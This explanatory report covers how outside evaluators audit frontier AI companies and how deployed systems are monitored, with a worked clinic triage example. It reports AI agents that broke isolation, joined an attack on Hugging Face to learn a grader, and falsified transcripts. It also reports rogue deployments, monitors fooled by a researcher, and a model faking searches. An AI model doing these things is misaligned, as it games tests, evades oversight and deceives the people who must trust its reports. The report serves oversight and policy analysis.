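The terms are much tighter than Altman's pledge suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee without that approval who wants to report a skipped safety test to Apollo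 would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules on publication are a compromise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's account of them. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its own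 limits as essential, and the right at least lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

OpenAI's program clearly meets the part of the letter's second condition that asks for several organizations, but not the fifth condition. Goodfire's role also seems inconsistent with independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. He still welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible.

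### What METR's access revealed

Three earlier METR projects give a better idea of what outsiders can achieve, because their results are already public.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the group checked this claim. METR received the full report, an internal critique by Anthropic's staff, and samples of test data. It then gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had penalized the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR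 had conducted only one interview when it published its review.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but it disagreed with some of the reasoning and thought Anthropic was too confident that the model wasn't silently recognizing its tests.

The most useful result came from a follow-up question by METR. Anthropic had first answered that training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of its report. Anthropic had not caught the problem on its own, and a reader of the published report could not have asked the question.

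METR had to take other things on trust, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into each model. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement but made no changes.

The second project, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible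 within months.

One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A real model would find this harder because it plans in writing. If the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

METR considers a periodic review of a whole company more promising than a review of one model at its release. Its summary describes no changes that the companies made as a result. The finding about hidden agents also applied only if someone was looking for them, and nobody was looking in July. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week after the break-in.

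### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI then invited METR to examine the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole audit at their lowest level would cost. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the company's planned fixes would help.

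The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its drafts that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check whether anything important was still missing, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

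About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked. They could already produce the test answers, which news reports had said they were trying to steal, but they expected the grader to check whether they had obtained the answers honestly. OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

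In this kind of investigation, the evidence comes from the systems under suspicion, a problem that financial auditors rarely face. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments, and METR can't rule out cleverer falsifications that it missed. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had taken part in the incident. METR warns that the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable and hard to check.

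OpenAI could redact any private information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and suggested changes to emphasis and tone, some of which METR adopted. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but a false statement would damage its reputation.

The investigation's effect on OpenAI is hard to determine. OpenAI published its own report the same day, drawing partly on METR's work. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists the changes OpenAI says it has made, including closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions and stronger isolation of models during tests. METR had no mandate to confirm these changes. Within months of the incident, however, OpenAI let one employee from METR and one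 from Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring, one of its main safeguards. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses.

### How often companies respond

METR's cases might be exceptional, because a company that invites an assessor probably intends to listen. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers a much wider range of outside evaluations. Casper, Singh and two colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these findings as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

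They found no specific and proportionate public response by the company in 154 of the 179 cases (86 percent). Some government policy response followed 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of the 40 involved binding action.

The true rate of response is probably higher than 14 percent, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A company counted as responsive only if it documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said publicly that the finding had prompted it. The other 86 percent could therefore include problems that companies fixed quietly. Anthropic might also count as unresponsive after METR's question about training, since it corrected a report and not a model. A buyer who reads about a weakness usually can't find out whether it still exists.

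Casper and colleagues compared these arrangements with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They want AI companies to be formally required to respond to findings, fix the problems and let someone verify the fixes.

Some findings have an effect even when the company does not respond to them. According to NPR, a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors, and led some people to call for new regulation. In early November, METR had reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on that subject.

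### Disputes over independence

The letter on embedded evaluators would allow companies to pay evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The evaluators would still rely on the companies they assess for income, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. METR refuses payment, but it can't work without access, which the companies also control. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Funding evaluators through the state or a pool of many companies would not remove this pressure unless they also had a right of access.

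Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with banks because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research center where it works also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

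The argument about social ties is partly about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. It has drawn many people into AI safety, and some of them now work for AI companies, for evaluators or for the donors who fund evaluators. Shared beliefs don't necessarily make an evaluator lenient, and someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may well be stricter with a developer than an ordinary accountant. But shared beliefs could lead evaluators and companies to overlook the same things, such as unfair hiring decisions if both are focused on rogue agents. This is a good reason to embed organizations with different backgrounds.

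*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay from inside the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators only claim to be independent. It also argues that their work shifts the burden of proof away from AI companies, because once outsiders are expected to find the danger, a company no longer has to show that its product is safe. The objection is fair where a company treats the absence of bad findings as proof of safety. It applies less to METR's review of the sabotage report, in which Anthropic had to make the case for safety and METR looked for flaws in it.

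Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. The three also wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

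Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate before they answer an evaluator's question. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect the company's secrets and the employees who talk to them. OpenAI's November terms contain such rules, though they favor the company.

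### Mandatory audits and what the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires audits of automated hiring tools, but only those that substantially assist or replace human judgment. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its managers still make the real choice, and a rejected applicant can't check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behavior.

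The center uses the law to illustrate a wider warning that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important causes of harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Suppose a law lets private bodies certify AI systems, and a company chooses both the body and the claim to be certified. It could pick an easy claim, pass, and then cite the certificate to customers, or in court when a different fault hurts someone, which would protect the company without making its customers any safer.

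Existing laws on frontier AI leave outside audits largely to the companies' discretion.

| Place | Enacted duties | Role of outside assessors |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce serious risks | A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, calls for independent assessment in some circumstances |
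| California | The Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but needn't use any |
| New York State | The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires safety plans and incident reports from January 2027 | Mainly state oversight of what companies disclose |
| United States, federal | No general duty to have frontier models audited | A voluntary framework for government access before release |

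OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* both to serve as its safety framework under the California act and to meet its European commitments. The document describes how the company assesses and limits risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control. An auditor could check the company against it, but publishing it doesn't require OpenAI to hire one.

The European Union has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, which include sorting emergency patients. These rules could therefore matter more to the clinic than any rule about frontier models. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

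The federal position in the United States is less clear than the table suggests. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. An analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies may therefore find it hard to refuse tests that are officially voluntary.

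Everything beyond this is still a proposal or a promise, including the White House accord. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys ideas from state and federal lawmakers, officials and companies. Some would require audits of particular uses of AI, and others would license private bodies to certify models, set up a single testing organization, or have a government body approve systems before release. Only some would give assessors a right of access that the company can't withdraw, which METR lacked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

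## How evidence from tests, use and audits is combined after release

Before release, nobody, not even an auditor with full access, knows exactly what people will ask a system to do, how often its faults will matter, or how its users' habits will change once they rely on it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, therefore argue that auditing should continue for as long as a system is in use. They warn that the inputs will change and that the correct answers may arrive late or never. For example, the clinic may not learn that a "routine" message was urgent until the patient is in hospital, and it may never find out.

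### Reviewing samples of real use

The most direct method is to draw a random sample of real conversations and have people or an AI model check each one for a defined problem. OpenAI has published estimates of this kind for ChatGPT. Gizmodo reports that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to 1.8 million of about 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. If the checking program wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 20,000, those mistakes would account for about half of the 1.8 million. These figures describe the users' condition, not the quality of ChatGPT's replies, but estimates of rare failures have the same weakness.

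A random sample contains few failures, so reviewers may prefer to look where failures are more likely. OpenAI has AI models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. This search helps reviewers find violations, but the results overstate how common violations are. For example, if the user's mood gets worse in a tenth of conversations, and 2 percent of those contain a violation compared with 1 percent of the rest, the overall rate is 1.1 percent. A reviewer who read only the conversations where the mood got worse would report 2 percent.

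Privacy limits who can do this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, collects the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Even with names removed, times and details of activity can identify a person.

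### Replaying recent conversations

Developers can also use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of an older model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
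3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs and record the rates as a forecast.
5. After release, count again in the same way and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied simulated deployment to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about tools. When the real rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only forbidden content. For that content, the forecast was right 92 percent of the time and the usual test 54 percent. The forecast's median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 7 or 15.

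For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9, and a developer can't know in advance which rates will change. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they expect can be fixed. They finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated their method after the model's release, so the forecasts weren't quite made in time to affect the release decision.

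Replayed conversations largely avoid models recognizing a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all items from traditional evaluations. Replaying an agent's work is harder because an untested agent could damage live systems, so OpenAI has another model imitate the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time, an AI judge could tell real from simulated sessions only about half the time, which is about what guessing would achieve.

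The method can't measure failures that occur less than once in about 200,000 messages. The main study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, everything sent through the API, and people who hadn't allowed the use of their data. If the clinic's assistant uses the API, these forecasts don't cover it. But the software company could replay the clinic's own recent messages, with permission, before it switches to a new model.

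Outsiders generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method was still right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Releasing in stages

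In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and widens access step by step. If a new model answered 1 percent of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would occur about 18 times in the first week. A replay of a million messages would have about a one in ten chance of including such a failure.

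A staged release depends on someone noticing the failures and on early users resembling later ones. Enthusiasts who volunteer for a preview may write clearer requests than the general public and forgive more mistakes. Slow effects, such as growing dependence on the system, may not appear before the next stage begins. The company also needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop the release, because otherwise each stage only delays a decision it has already made.

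### Incident reports

Users and staff can report failures that no reviewer thought to look for, but many failures never reach a database. A patient whose message waited too long, for example, may not know that software sorted it. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that they didn't know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to a security flaw. Rao and colleagues add that each public incident database has its own criteria.

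The number of reports also means little without a record of how much people used the system. Suppose one clinic reports 5 emergencies handled late among 50,000 messages, and another reports 2 among 4,000. The second clinic's rate is five times higher, at 5 per 10,000 messages compared with 1 per 10,000. A rise in reports can also be a good sign, because it may mean that staff have started to report problems they used to ignore.

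### What driving records can and can't show

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses years of public incident data from automated driving to show how accurate records can mislead. California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report how far they drove and how often the automated system disengaged. Disengagements per mile do not reliably show which company is safest, because each company chose its own cars, routes and testing strategy. A company that tested on quiet suburban roads could look better than one that tested downtown. The reports also left out some tests, including those outside the state, on private roads and in simulation. California's motor vehicle department says that the reports describe individual companies' activity and are not direct comparisons.

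The federal road safety agency collects crash reports. These can be incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and the data aren't adjusted for miles driven. A company whose cars send back detailed data may also report more crashes than others simply because it learns of more.

Lin and colleagues identify five ways in which such data can fail to support a comparison:

| Mismatch | In driving | In the clinic |
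|---|---|---|
| Concept | A disengagement isn't the same as danger | A complaint isn't the same as a missed emergency |
| Exposure | Companies drive different distances | Clinics receive different numbers of messages |
| Setting | Roads and weather differ | Patients and opening hours differ |
| Capture | Some companies learn of more crashes | Some clinics follow up more patients |
| Governance | The company holds the best data | The software company may hold the logs |

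One study used Waymo's own mileage records to compare its cars with human drivers over 7.14 million driverless miles. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison from public crash reports, but the company had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would still let companies take part in such work, because they often hold the only usable data, but ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication. Even 7 million miles is far too few for the rarest outcomes, since showing a difference in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

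Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", which evaluators write before they interpret the data. It states the claim the measurement is meant to support, the conditions under which the claim holds, and the assumptions that connect the two. A dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows why the claim should come first. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organization ProPublica found that the program's false alarm rates differed between racial groups. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group, so a given score meant the same risk. ProPublica and the developer were using different definitions of fairness, so more data alone would not have settled the argument.

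The contract is only a concept so far. Lin and colleagues haven't tested whether it leads to fewer wrong conclusions, and a company could fill one in with convenient assumptions. But readers can more easily challenge assumptions that are written down.

### The structure of a safety case

A safety case combines many pieces of evidence into one structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, explains the method using an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The safety case first specifies the pump, its uses and the level of safety required. It then divides the claim into smaller ones, each about a hazard: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. It keeps dividing these claims until evidence can support each one directly.

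Hawkins separates this *risk argument* from two others. A *confidence argument* gives reasons to trust the evidence, for example that qualified engineers wrote the design document. An *operational argument* covers what must stay true in use, for example that hospital staff follow the manual. Some of its evidence, such as training records, doesn't exist until the pump is in use, so nobody can finish the safety case before release.

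At every step, the developers also have to look for challenges to their own argument. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false. An *undercutting* challenge shows that the reasons for a claim are weak, though the claim may still be true. In the pump example, earlier experience shows that some patients are allergic to the pump's materials, a hazard missing from the list. The developers add it to the list and to the argument, and set up a way for users to report further hazards.

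For the clinic, the main claim could be that the assistant is safe enough to sort weekday messages as long as a nurse reads every pile before closing time. A record of a missed heart attack would rebut a claim that the assistant catches them all. Finding that all the test messages came from spring would undercut a claim about its accuracy in winter.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Critics object that people who write safety cases start with the conclusion. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative cites the review as evidence that safety cases can create a culture of paperwork at the expense of real safety. But Hawkins, a safety case specialist, points out that the review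 also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Hawkins and two other specialists, Habli and Alexander, accept that the criticism about confirmation bias is credible.

AI developers have the same temptation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks and, perhaps without noticing, picks test tasks that are unlikely to reveal that ability. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model just before release. They compare this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case written after a model is complete can't influence how the developer trained it.

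Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that companies instead publish the main evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views, and have outsiders review it. It predicts that a company would very likely go ahead even without a good safety case, so its researchers would be under pressure to write a bad one. The post also gives the main counterargument, which is about the burden of proof, as is ControlAI's objection to outside evaluators. A company that only has to report the evidence it has can avoid looking for problems and then truthfully say that it found few.

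Redwood Research agrees about the burden of proof and would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, open to criticism. That arrangement seems better, though the post has no measurements of how either format affects what researchers write. Hawkins's built-in challenges should also help, but the developers still choose which ones to take seriously. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it asked a follow-up question that exposed a mistake Anthropic's staff had missed.

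### The clinic's numbers

Suppose the developer reports that its model scores 92 percent on a medical exam. The clinic then tests the complete assistant on 400 of its own old messages, 40 of which are urgent. The assistant flags 34 of the 40, or 85 percent. Because 40 is a small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 71 to 93 percent.

If the clinic receives U urgent messages a week, the assistant flags a share s of them, and the nurses notice a share c of those it misses, then the number that nobody notices in time is

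U × (1 − s) × (1 − c).

With 200 urgent messages a week, the assistant misses about 30, or between 14 and 58 given the interval. If the nurses catch 80 percent of those when they read the other piles, about 6 a week are still missed, or between about 3 and 12.

The exam score isn't used in this calculation. The nurses' catch rate matters much more, but it is the weakest number because the clinic has assumed it. At a catch rate of 50 percent, 15 urgent messages a week would go uncaught, and at 95 percent only one or two would. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that human review can exist in name only if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, and that many good experiences with a system may lead people to rely on it too much. The messages the assistant misses may also be hard for people to recognize, so a catch rate measured on typical urgent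 messages could be too high.

Verification, evaluation and audit would each test different parts of the estimate:

| Figure | What it assumes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 92% on the exam | The score comes from the version and settings in the contract | *Verification:* rerun the exam on that version |
| 34 of 40 urgent messages flagged | The labels are right, and future messages will be similar | *Evaluation:* test the assistant on newer messages. *Audit:* check who chose and labeled the messages, and whether the company adjusted the assistant after seeing them |
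| 200 urgent messages a week | The count includes urgent messages that nobody recognized at first | *Verification:* recount from the clinic's records. *Evaluation:* have a doctor label a random sample |
| Nurses catch 80% of misses | Nurses have time to read every pile carefully | *Evaluation:* add realistic test messages to the routine pile. *Audit:* compare staffing and reading times with the written procedure |
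| About 6 left each week | All the assumptions above except the one about the exam | *Monitoring:* count the emergencies that the clinic discovers late |

The clinic could improve the 85 percent estimate without putting patients at risk. For four weeks, the nurses would read messages in order of arrival, as before, while the assistant labeled them without showing the nurses the labels. That would provide about 800 urgent messages and narrow the interval to about 2.5 points either way. It wouldn't show how many of the assistant's misses the nurses catch, because they would not yet be relying on the labels.

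Once the assistant is in use, the clinic could reread a random sample from the lower piles. The clinic receives about 2,000 messages a week. If they have the same mix as the test, about 30 of the roughly 1,800 in those piles are urgent. A sample of 100 would contain one or two of these on average, and none in about one week out of five. A clean sample from a single week is therefore weak evidence.

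Whether 6 urgent messages a week waiting too long is acceptable depends on how many did before the clinic bought the assistant. If it was 15 a week, the assistant is a clear improvement, though the clinic should still try to reduce the number. If it was 2, the clinic should stop using the assistant.

### When to test again

Hawkins lists three reasons to reopen a safety case: new evidence against it, a change to the system or the way people use it, and problems that come up in routine safety management, which includes periodic reviews. For the clinic, these could lead to the following rules:

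| Trigger | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new model, new instructions, a new tool or a different effort setting | Verify what changed, then rerun the test on the clinic's messages |
| New patients, a new language or a seasonal illness | Label and test a fresh sample of messages |
| Fewer nurses, new hours or a redesigned screen | Measure the nurses' catch rate again |
| A serious missed emergency, here or at another clinic with the same assistant | Find the cause and search the records for similar cases |
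| More late emergencies than a limit set in advance | Retest both the assistant and the nurses |
| A fixed date, even if nothing seems to have changed | Review a new sample and confirm the version |

The fixed date is necessary because behavior can change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical kind of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

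If 6 late emergencies a week is normal and the cases occur independently, chance alone would push the count to a weekly limit of 12 or above in about 2 percent of weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the true rate doubled to 12 a week, the count would reach the limit in only about half of weeks. A limit of 35 over four weeks has about the same false alarm rate and would detect a doubling 98 percent of the time, but patients could be at greater risk for a month before anyone noticed. The clinic could use both limits, but it would get some extra false alarms.

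Hawkins also recommends deciding how to keep people safe during an investigation, which may mean restricting the system or switching it off. The nurses can go back to reading messages in order of arrival if the clinic still has enough nurses.
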